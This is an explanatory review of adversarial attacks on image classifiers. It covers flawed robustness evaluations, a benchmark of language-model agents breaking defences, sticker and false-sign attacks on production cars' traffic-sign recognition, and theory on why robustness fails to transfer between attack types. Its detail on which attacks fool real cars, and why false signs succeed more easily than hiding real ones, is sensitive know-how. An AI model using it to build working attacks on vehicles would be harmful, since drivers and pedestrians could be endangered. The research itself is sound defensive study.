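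This figure shows that an attack is weak, but not how much the attack overstates robustness. AutoAttack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 27.1 points. If it had found 60% of the vulnerable images, the true drop would have been about 45 points, leaving a robust accuracy of 44%, but the actual robust accuracy was at most 11%.

Gradients that look meaningful to people, such as those resembling a cat, are poor evidence that a network is robust. Many robust networks have them, but a network can also have them with very little robustness, as ME-Net did, one of the defences broken in 2020.

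### Errors in the attack

The first version of this rebuttal exaggerated how badly its attack broke the defence. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a colour value could have moved by k × 8/255. Some perturbations were ten times the allowed size, or about a third of the full brightness range. Fort found the bug, and the corrected attack still broke the defence.

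Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk. A separate program then compares them with the originals and runs them through the original defence, so a mistake in the attack code can't also corrupt the check.

Comparisons between attacks can be unreliable too. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred attacks that rely on transfer from one model to another and retested them under uniform settings. Some did not beat older methods. MI-FGSM, an early attack that carries momentum from one step to the next, had an average success rate of 38.3% across 13 models and defences, while three later variants averaged 31.4%, 32.3% and 36.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the original papers made unfair comparisons.

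### How much can 100 images show?

Zhang and colleagues used 100 test images. They report the final CIFAR-10 result as 11.3% ± 2.5, but the 2.5 is the spread over ten runs on the same images. It reflects the randomness of the defence and the attack, and leaves out the luck of which images they tested. For a measured accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the standard error from that luck is about

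√( p(1 − p) / n )

and the usual 95% margin is about twice as large:

| Number of images | Margin around 61.8% | Margin around 11.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.5 points | ±6.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | ±2.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±0.6 points |

With 100 images tested, accuracy under the same attack could be anywhere from about 5% to 18% on the full test set. Even 18% is far below 61.8%, so the main conclusion holds. The drop from 32.6% to 27.5% is less certain, although using the same images for both attacks removes some of the error.

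The RobustBench tutorial shows how misleading a small sample can be. It runs the first two parts of AutoAttack on 50 images and gets a robust accuracy of 52%. The same network scores 59.5% under the full AutoAttack on the whole test set. The full version includes more attacks and should give a lower figure on the same images, so the 50 images must have been harder than average.

### Can language models do the testing?

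Adaptive attacks take expert time, and a researcher gets little credit for breaking a single defence. AutoAdvExBench measures whether language-model agents could do this work. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the perturbation budget. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. By this standard, AutoAttack did not break "Ensemble everything everywhere", because it left accuracy at 61.8%, more than half of the clean 88.9%. The attack on the copy without CrossMax did break it.

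To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitably varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run, even after several hours of work. They got 51 implementations from 46 papers working, and added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a course that teaches how to attack them.

In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Success on one set did not reliably predict success on the other. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 30%.

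An earlier version of the paper traced where agents got stuck. It split the work into four tasks, and the best agent at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed them for the following numbers of the 51 real defences:

| Task | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Compute usable gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out PGD | 11 |

Many of the agents' failures to break a defence had little to do with its robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. When gradient masking blocked an attack, the agents followed the useless gradient and never worked out how to repair it.

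These scores come from 2024 and 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The attacks already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. But an agent's failure to break a defence proves no more about that defence than any other failed attack does.

### What a sound claim must state

A complete claim about the network at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard would be roughly that its accuracy on the 10,000 test images is 93.7% without an attack and at most 73.7% when an attacker who knows the whole network can change each colour value by up to 8/255. It would also include the fact that RobustBench lists no stronger attack than AutoAttack.

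That is enough for an ordinary adversarially trained network. A new kind of defence needs more evidence, given how many have failed:

- The adaptive attacks that its inventors tried on each unusual component, such as removing the component, bypassing it when computing gradients or averaging over its randomness.
- Signs that these attacks work, such as a high pass rate on the unit test and an accuracy that falls to zero as the budget grows.
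- The settings of every attack, and the accuracy on images that survive all of them.
- The number of test images and the resulting margin of error.
- The attacked images themselves, so that others can measure the perturbations and check that people still see the original object.

If a defence uses randomness, the robustness claim must also define what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a classifier labels an attacked image correctly 90% of the time. A test that runs the classifier once will usually count the image as correctly classified, but an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one wrong answer.

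## Do physical attacks work on real products?

A car with traffic-sign recognition must find a sign in the camera image, label it, and then show it to the driver or act on it. Most papers on physical attacks test only the first two steps, usually on a public object detector, a network that locates and labels objects. An attack can fool the detector without making the car do anything wrong.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

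Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Each attack used stickers to stop the car from detecting a sign.

The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on them to fool the cars' models too. They chose the three hiding attacks that had already fooled models they weren't designed on in physical tests: RP2 (the road-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues, adapted to detectors), SIB and FTE. Three attacks on two detectors gave six sticker patterns for each sign. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, including one car that could recognise both. Testing six patterns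 against each of these five functions gave 30 combinations, and the researchers drove past the sign three times for each.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original paper | Patterns that worked: stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

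The attack worked on all three drives in 2 of the 30 combinations and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the best published record and had fooled a commercial car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars in these tests.

Errors in rebuilding the attacks are an unlikely explanation. None of the three attacks had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them and repeated the original tests on the original models. The rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%, respectively.

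Three drives are too few to measure the success rate of any one combination. If an attack fails all three times, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/3)). An attack that works all three times could have a true rate of only 37%. Wang, Xie and colleagues think more drives would change little, because the car has many chances to detect the sign on each approach. Testing 14 signs three times took over two hours per car, and with 30 drives per sign the daylight would have changed too much for a fair comparison. The two earlier papers that tested a commercial car tried each attack only once.

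The conditions were also narrow: a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. (They included a fifth brand to conceal which four they had tested.)

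### Signs that stay in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded every time as if the sign were still there. They stored the sign until they had passed its location, whereas ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds after last detecting it. Car 1 no longer stored the sign after 20 seconds, the shortest wait tested.

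This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. A hiding attack has to work at every moment the car could detect and store the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose an attack always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half. Its average success rate is 50%, but it would always fail to hide a sign and always succeed in faking one.

The researchers turned this into two measures of success for the whole system:

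hiding = Π fᵢ^(m/n)

false sign = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

where m = d/(v·t)

Here d is the distance over which the system can detect the sign. This distance is divided into n stretches, and fᵢ is the share of video frames in stretch i on which the attack works. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time the system needs to detect and store a sign, so m is the number of separate chances it has to store the sign. At 25 mph, with d at 30 metres and t at half a second, m is about five.

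If a system has ten independent chances to detect a sign and an attack works 90% of the time at each, the attack hides the sign on about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰), because it has to work all ten times. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once, so at the same rate it fails on one in ten billion approaches (0.1¹⁰). Even if it worked only 20% of the time at each chance, it would produce a false sign on 89% of approaches.

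The formulas overstate this difference if the outcomes in different frames are not independent. Consecutive frames look similar, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, hiding and faking would both succeed 90% of the time in the first example.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the hiding formula to printed stop signs that they had filmed outdoors, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second:

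| Attack | Model used in the design: average per frame | Whole system | Six other models: average per frame | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 scores poorly in the second column because it worked on only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, and a low success rate in one distance range is enough to make the whole product low.

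The last column averages 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars than the published rates are. But memory can't be the whole explanation, and the researchers call it only a potential major factor. Car 1 had no lasting memory for stop signs and still resisted all six patterns, while stop-sign recognition in car 2, the only function that any attack defeated, did have lasting memory. Perhaps most of the patterns transferred poorly to detectors they were not designed on.

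### False signs on production cars

False signs should be the greater danger, according to the formulas. SIB has a version that makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none, and it would succeed 64.2% of the time on unfamiliar models, against 12.4% for the version that hides a real one. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars.

A later study with two of the same researchers did try them on cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a method called DiffSign, in which an image generator makes patterns that look like logos or street art but that a detector labels as a chosen sign. They drove two production cars past the patterns ten times per scenario, moving the car away between drives to clear its memory. In 97% of the drives, the display showed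 a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign.

An attack of this kind counts only if people don't see a sign where the detector does. When Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether images contained a real sign, 21% said yes for DiffSign's patterns and 90% for genuine signs. Another of their experiments suggests that people recognise a stop sign mainly by the word "STOP", while the detector relies more on shape and colour. When stop signs were generated without the word, only 19% of people's answers identified a stop sign, but the detector still reported one 82% of the time.

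This is strong evidence that false signs can work on some commercial cars, but it comes from tests of two cars on a sunny afternoon. The description of the drives also includes no test with a harmless poster of similar shape and colour, so it is hard to tell how much the optimisation contributed.

A false sign also has to be recognised from far enough away to affect how the car drives. In a driving simulator, a car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs but never stopped for those made by two older methods. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance at which the signs are recognised. In outdoor tests, a detector recognised DiffSign's pattern from 30 metres away but SIB's only from about 15 metres, which leaves little time to react.

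### From a missed sign to a missed stop

*Dynamic Deception* (2026) distinguishes model-level tests, which measure only the detector's output, from system-level tests, which check whether the detector's errors change how the car drives. System-level tests usually run in a closed loop, in which the car's movements determine what its camera records next.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, ran closed-loop tests of attacks that hide stop signs from detectors. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from the road at distances of 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign in each distance range. They then used these rates in a simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the detections there, while the tracking,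 planning and control software ran as usual.

The five attacks tested had average success rates of 5.2% to 71.2% against the detectors. None made the car run a stop sign at any speed from 25 to 35 mph at which it reliably stopped for a clean sign. The attacks worked mostly at long range, where missed detections had the least effect on whether the car stopped. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the attacked sign, one of the detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was already tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

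Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. They optimised the stickers for the distances between the point where a detector first finds a clean sign and the last point where the car can still stop. They also changed how the optimisation weighted sign sizes, which earlier attacks had weighted equally. A car at constant speed takes twice as long to drive from 40 metres to 20 as from 20 to 10, so its camera records far more frames in which the sign is small. The correct weight is therefore proportional to 1/s², where s is the size of the sign in the picture. With both changes, the car failed to stop at the sign in about 70% of runs on average.

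The zero result for the original attacks also depends on the software settings and the object. When the simulated car braked more gently at 35 mph, one of the original attacks made it run the stop sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without any redesign.

Automatic emergency braking or a driver who steps in could prevent some of these failures, but *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) points out that most attack studies ignore existing safeguards like these.

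In some newer driving systems, one network plans the car's path directly from sensor data, so there is no separate sign detector or tracker to limit the effect of errors. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that a single patch designed to work across many scenes raised one such planner's rate of unsafe time-to-collision from 4.9% to 22.8% on recorded drives. A second planner was much less sensitive to the patch. The test did not use a real car, but it is a reason not to assume that model errors always fade before they affect how the car drives.

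### One patch, many viewpoints

A single success rate can also hide large differences between viewing positions. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) printed patches designed to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label. They attached the patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object about 300 times from different positions.

They compared the results with predictions from two methods. The usual method warps a flat picture of the patch to fit the viewing angle and pastes it onto a clean image. Their own method, AdvScene, builds a 3D model of the scene from photographs, attaches the patch to the object's surface and renders the result from each camera position.

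| Distance | Angle from head-on | Success in photographs | Predicted by flat overlay | Predicted by AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
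| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The flat overlay looks acceptable on average, but it predicts a success rate of about 60% for close, sideways views where the real patch almost never worked. An overlay can keep the pattern readable at angles that would leave a real patch foreshortened or partly out of sight.

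AdvScene's overall prediction is within a percentage point of the actual success rate, partly because errors in different rows cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, the range that matters most on a road, it overestimates success by about 15 to 17 points. In the photographs, sideways views were the worst for the attack under 1 metre but the best between 1 and 3 metres, possibly because, with only seven scenes, the two rows contain different mixes of objects.

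Yuan and Zhang then used AdvScene on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. Patches usually worked best near the view they were designed for and lost much of their effect as the camera moved away. Larger patches worked better but failed in the same kinds of position. Of the usual techniques for making patches work in the physical world, only optimising them over many viewing conditions, especially changes of angle and scale, greatly widened the range in which they worked. In the driving scenes, moving the camera in one direction often weakened the attack more than moving it in the other, because a car approaches a roadside sign from one side. Yuan and Zhang did not vary the weather or test complete driving systems.

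### What a physical trial should report

A high attack success rate means little without the detector's failure rate on an unaltered sign. The 71.2% in the closed-loop study is an average over nine stretches of road, and in the five farthest ones the detector never found even the clean sign. A clean stop sign scored the same way has an "attack success rate" of 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one, so nearly all of the attack's effect was within 10 metres. Yuan and Zhang avoid this problem in their untargeted and hiding tests by reporting the attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it.

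A harmless sticker of the same size is an even better comparison, because covering part of an object can alone cause errors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, made this comparison on digital images. On one dataset, the detectors' average precision, a standard score where higher is better, was 28.3% with the adversarial patch, 50.5% with a plain white patch and 54.2% with a grey one. For the printed patches, however, Zhu and colleagues show example photographs and describe the success rates as high without giving figures.

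Readers of a physical test also need to know:

- **The number of separate trials.** Hundreds of frames from one video are not hundreds of independent tests.
- **The success rate at each distance and angle, and the car's speed.** An average can hide a failure at the distance where the car has to brake.
- **The lighting.** DiffSign's false stop sign worked on 85.4% of frames on sunny days and 47.8% at night.
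- **The size of the print.** Ji and colleagues printed their attacked traffic signs on A4 paper, which made them much smaller than real signs.
- **What counts as success.** A missed frame, a missing symbol on the dashboard and a missed stop are three different results.

### How much does one vulnerable car matter?

Published success rates overstate the danger that a given sticker poses to a given car. Many were measured on the same model the researchers used to design the attack, and the averages often include distances at which missing a sign has no consequences. A pattern copied from a paper and stuck on a stop sign would most likely have no effect.

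Two published patterns hid the stop sign from car 2 on all six drives, though neither was designed for that car, so 6.67% is not the chance that an attack will succeed against it. An attacker who can choose the target and test patterns on the same model beforehand can ignore the average over other cars. A consistent failure is also more useful to an attacker than an occasional one, and other cars of that model with the same software would probably share it.

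The study recorded only what appeared on the dashboard, so it does not show that car 2 would have driven through the junction. An attentive driver would still have seen the sign, but the risk is greater in cars that respond to signs automatically. Wang, Xie and colleagues reported the failure to the manufacturer but could not determine its cause from outside the system. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that the car's detector may have been older than the ones academics use.

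## Why does robustness to one kind of attack fail against another?

An attacker whose sticker fails to fool a classifier can try recolouring, warping or noise instead. A defence therefore has to resist kinds of attack it was not trained on, and most do so only partly. Researchers have measured this shortfall in some detail but have proved much less about its causes.

### ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA to measure the carry-over of robustness. They adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using eight attacks at various budgets. Six of the attacks count as unforeseen for a network trained on L∞ or L2 noise:

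- L1 noise.
- Elastic, which warps the picture smoothly.
- JPEG, which changes the frequency values that a JPEG file stores instead of the pixels.
- Fog and Snow, the optimised weather attacks.
- Gabor, which overlays striped noise and optimises properties such as the direction of the stripes.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark divides a network's accuracy by what training against the same attack can achieve:

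score(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the network's accuracy under attack A at strength εₖ, and the sums run over six strengths. ATA is the best accuracy Kang and colleagues reached at that strength by training a ResNet-50 against A. A score of 50 means the network classifies half as many images correctly as networks trained against A.

The table gives budgets on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so an L∞ budget of 4 is the usual ImageNet limit.

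| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
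| L2, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Some robustness carries over to other attacks. Training at the usual L∞ budget raised the mean score on unforeseen attacks from 14.0 to 42.3. Above a budget of 8, the L∞ score and the unforeseen-attack score diverged. Between budgets of 4 and 32, the L∞ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the mean over unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Someone who tested only against L∞ noise would have chosen a budget of 16 and missed the drop in robustness to unforeseen attacks.

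L2 training did better, with a best mean of 50.7, but the networks trained against each attack all scored above 80 on that attack.

### More attacks and newer models

Kang and colleagues later revised the benchmark with a larger team. The new version has 19 attacks, uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes and reports plain accuracy averaged over eight core attacks. These are the results for three versions of ResNet-50:

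| Attack | What it changes | Ordinary training | L∞, 8/255 | L2, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Stored frequency values | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | Positions of pixels | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | Overlays rings like wood grain | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | Shifts colours within horizontal bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
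| Pixel | Blurs blocks into single colours | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | Overlays striped noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Mean | | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Both kinds of noise training helped against every attack, though only barely against Kaleidoscope and Gabor. The revision recommends L2 training as the stronger baseline, but on these figures its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Without JPEG, the means are 10.4% for L∞ training and 10.2% for L2 training. The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10 when the team trained on 50 million generated images; L2 training averaged 51.2% and L∞ training 51.5%.

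In a multiple-choice test, people labelled 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of clean ones, so images that no longer match their labels cannot explain such low classifier accuracy.

Some newer networks did better without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large averaged 19.2% accuracy over the eight attacks, although L∞ noise of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. DINOv2, a large network trained mostly on unlabelled images, had the highest average at 27.7%, ahead of an adversarially trained vision transformer at 25.8%.

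DINOv2's lead is uncertain because it may depend on the optimiser used in the attacks. Its accuracy against L∞ noise was 15.3% under PGD but 0.0% when the team used two of the attacks from AutoAttack. The same change lowered an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight core attacks also use PGD to optimise their settings, so a better optimiser might lower DINOv2's 27.7% too.

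### MultiRobustBench

An average over attacks can hide a complete failure against one of them. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. The attacks were L1, L2 and L∞ noise, recolouring, two kinds of warp, two JPEG attacks and changes within an LPIPS limit. As in ImageNet-UA, each model's accuracy against an attack was divided by that of a network trained against the same attack at the same strength.

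The best average score was 67.8 out of 100, but the best worst-case score was only 3.3. Since no network can be more than 100% accurate, even the model with the best worst-case score must have been at most 3.3% accurate under at least one attack, compared with 10% for a program that always answers "cat".

This result reflects attack strength as well as carry-over, because the attacks are much stronger than those used in training. The L∞ attacks reach about 25/255, while the L∞-trained models were trained at 8/255. The L2 attacks reach 2.5, five times the usual training budget. A model could therefore fail even against a stronger version of the attack it was trained on.

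The scores for single attacks, averaged over all strengths, are better evidence. Warps were the hardest to resist. No model scored above 38.5 against elastic warps or above 50.4 against the warps of Xiao and colleagues. In 2026, *Auto-ART*, a review by one independent researcher, still ranked worst-case robustness to several attacks as the field's largest open gap.

### The perturbation sets differ

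The simplest explanation is that training covers one set of changes and the new attack uses another. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets allow very different changes, even though all of them limit pixel noise:

| Budget | Largest change to one value | How many of the 3,072 values can change by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 0.031 | 3,072 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 254 |
| L1, 2000/255 (about 7.8) | 1 | 250 |

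An L2 attacker can change one value by 16 times the L∞ limit. An L∞ attacker can change every value at once, producing a change with an L2 size of about 1.7, which is 3.5 times the L2 limit.

A network that resists every L2 change of up to 0.5 must also resist every L∞ change of up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. A network that resists every L∞ change of up to 8/255 must also resist every L2 change of up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 limit of 0.5. For changes larger than these, robustness under one norm does not guarantee robustness under the other.

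A network may still withstand an attack that it has no guarantee against. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against one attack at a time and tested them on others. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages they report.

| Trained against | L∞ noise, 4/255 | L1 noise, 2000/255 | Rotations and shifts |
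|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| L∞ noise | 71.0% | about 19% | about 9% |
| L1 noise | 53.4% | 66.2% | not tested |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | not tested | about 83% |

Robustness carried over better from L1 training to L∞ attacks than the reverse. An L∞ perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 4/255 has an L1 size of 48, six times the size used to train the L1 network, yet that network still classified 53.4% of the images correctly. The L∞-trained network did much worse against L1 noise.

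In ImageNet-UA, something about training against large L∞ changes must have made the networks worse at resisting other kinds of changes. The L2 score dropped from 73.6 to 41.9 when the L∞ training budget rose from 4 to 32. Differences between the sets of allowed changes cannot explain this drop either, because the larger budget includes every change the smaller one allows, and more.

### When no classifier can resist both

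Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a conflict is sometimes unavoidable. Their example replaces pictures with lists of numbers. Each list has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of clue to it:

- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random number with mean y·η and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny.

Suppose p₀ is 0.9, d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The attacker may either change every feature by up to 2η = 0.04 (an L∞ budget) or make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2 (an L1 budget).

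| Classifier | No attack | L∞ attack | L1 attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 90% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |

A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands the L∞ attack, which barely moves that feature, but fails against the L1 attack, which can reverse it. A classifier that relies on the sum of the weak features withstands the L1 attack, which lowers the sum by only 2, but fails against the L∞ attack, which lowers it by 400.

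No cleverer classifier can escape this:

1. Take an example labelled +1 and lower every weak feature by 2η. The L∞ budget allows this. The weak features now have mean −η, as if the label were −1, while the strong feature still points to +1.
2. Take an example labelled −1 and reverse its strong feature. This uses an L1 budget of exactly 2. The strong feature now points to +1 as often as it would for a real +1, while the weak features still have mean −η.
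3. The altered examples from steps 1 and 2 have identical distributions, so no classifier can tell them apart. If it answers +1 on a fraction q of them, it is wrong on 1 − q of the first group and q of the second. The two error rates add up to 1.
4. The same holds with the labels swapped. Averaged over both attacks and both labels, the error rate is therefore at least 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

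Tramèr and Boneh also proved a similar tradeoff between robustness to L∞ noise and robustness to rotations and shifts. In that setting, the features form a grid, and a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier can resist the shift by ignoring every position where the strong feature might be, but then it depends on weak features that L∞ noise can reverse. As the number of possible positions grows, the lowest possible average error approaches 1/2.

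These proofs show that a conflict can exist in the data itself, whatever the network or training method. They don't show that it exists in photographs, and Tramèr and Boneh note that their data are much simpler than real images. On CIFAR-10 the conflict was far milder. A network trained against both L∞ and L1 noise kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose the more damaging type for each image. Without any conflict, its expected accuracy would have been at most 66.2%. Even this gap may be due to the training, because the network fitted its attacked training images perfectly and might have done better with more data.

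### Mixtures of two attacks

An attacker can also combine two families, using part of the budget for each. Whether this helps depends on the families. Combining L∞ and L1 noise doesn't help against a linear classifier. If L∞ noise alone can lower the classifier's score by at most A, and L1 noise alone by at most B, then an attacker who uses a share β of the budget for L∞ noise and the rest for L1 noise can lower it by at most βA + (1 − β)B, which is never more than the larger of A and B.

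This argument fails for rotations, because moving the features changes which ones the classifier gives weight to. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for a large group of linear classifiers on their artificial data, an attack that mixes noise with shifts is strictly stronger than one that chooses between them.

Their experiments on networks trained against two types of attack support this. They compared an attacker who chooses one type per image with one who mixes the two. Mixing L∞ noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing L∞ with L1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. A network can therefore resist two types of attack separately and still be vulnerable to their combination.

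### Relying on what the attack leaves intact

In the proof, a classifier resists an attack by relying on features that the attack cannot change much. Adversarial training may teach real networks to do the same. For example, faint noise cannot move a cat's outline, so a network trained on noisy images might learn to rely on outlines, which a warp can bend.

The clearest experimental support comes from an MNIST network, trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, that Tramèr and Boneh inspected. Its first layer filtered out pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black (0), and an L∞ attacker cannot raise them above that threshold, but an L2 attacker with a limit of 2 can turn four of them white. The network kept 91.4% accuracy under L∞ attack but only 11.3% under L2 attack, barely more than an ordinary network's 8.5%.

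In this case the researchers could see the feature and explain why it fails. Nobody has traced the failures on ImageNet to particular features in this way, so the explanation is still a conjecture there.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, proved a more general link between features and carry-over. They split a network into a part h that turns an image into a list of features and a final part that turns the features into an answer. S is the set of changes used in training, and T is a larger set that contains S and the unforeseen changes. The variation of the features over T is

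V(h, T) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

This is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images. The theorem limits how much the worst-case loss can rise when the attacker moves from S to T:

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ is the most the final part's output can change per unit of change in the features, and ρ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in that output. The most damaging image in S and the most damaging image in T both belong to T, so their features differ by no more than the largest feature distance within T. If σ is 3, ρ is 1 and the variation is 0.2, the loss can rise by at most 3 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.6.

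The bound shows that stable features are enough for robustness to carry over to another attack, but unstable features don't necessarily cause failure, since features can change a lot without changing the classifier's prediction. A defender also cannot calculate V(h, T) for an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

### Overfitting to the training attack

Kang and colleagues suggest that networks trained at large L∞ budgets fit L∞ noise so closely that they generalise worse to other attacks. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones, because the L∞ scores come from test images and kept rising up to a budget of 16.

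Lower clean accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. The network trained at an L2 budget of 4,800 had lower clean accuracy than the one trained at an L∞ budget of 32 (68.3% against 70.8%), but it scored higher on unforeseen attacks (50.5 against 31.8).

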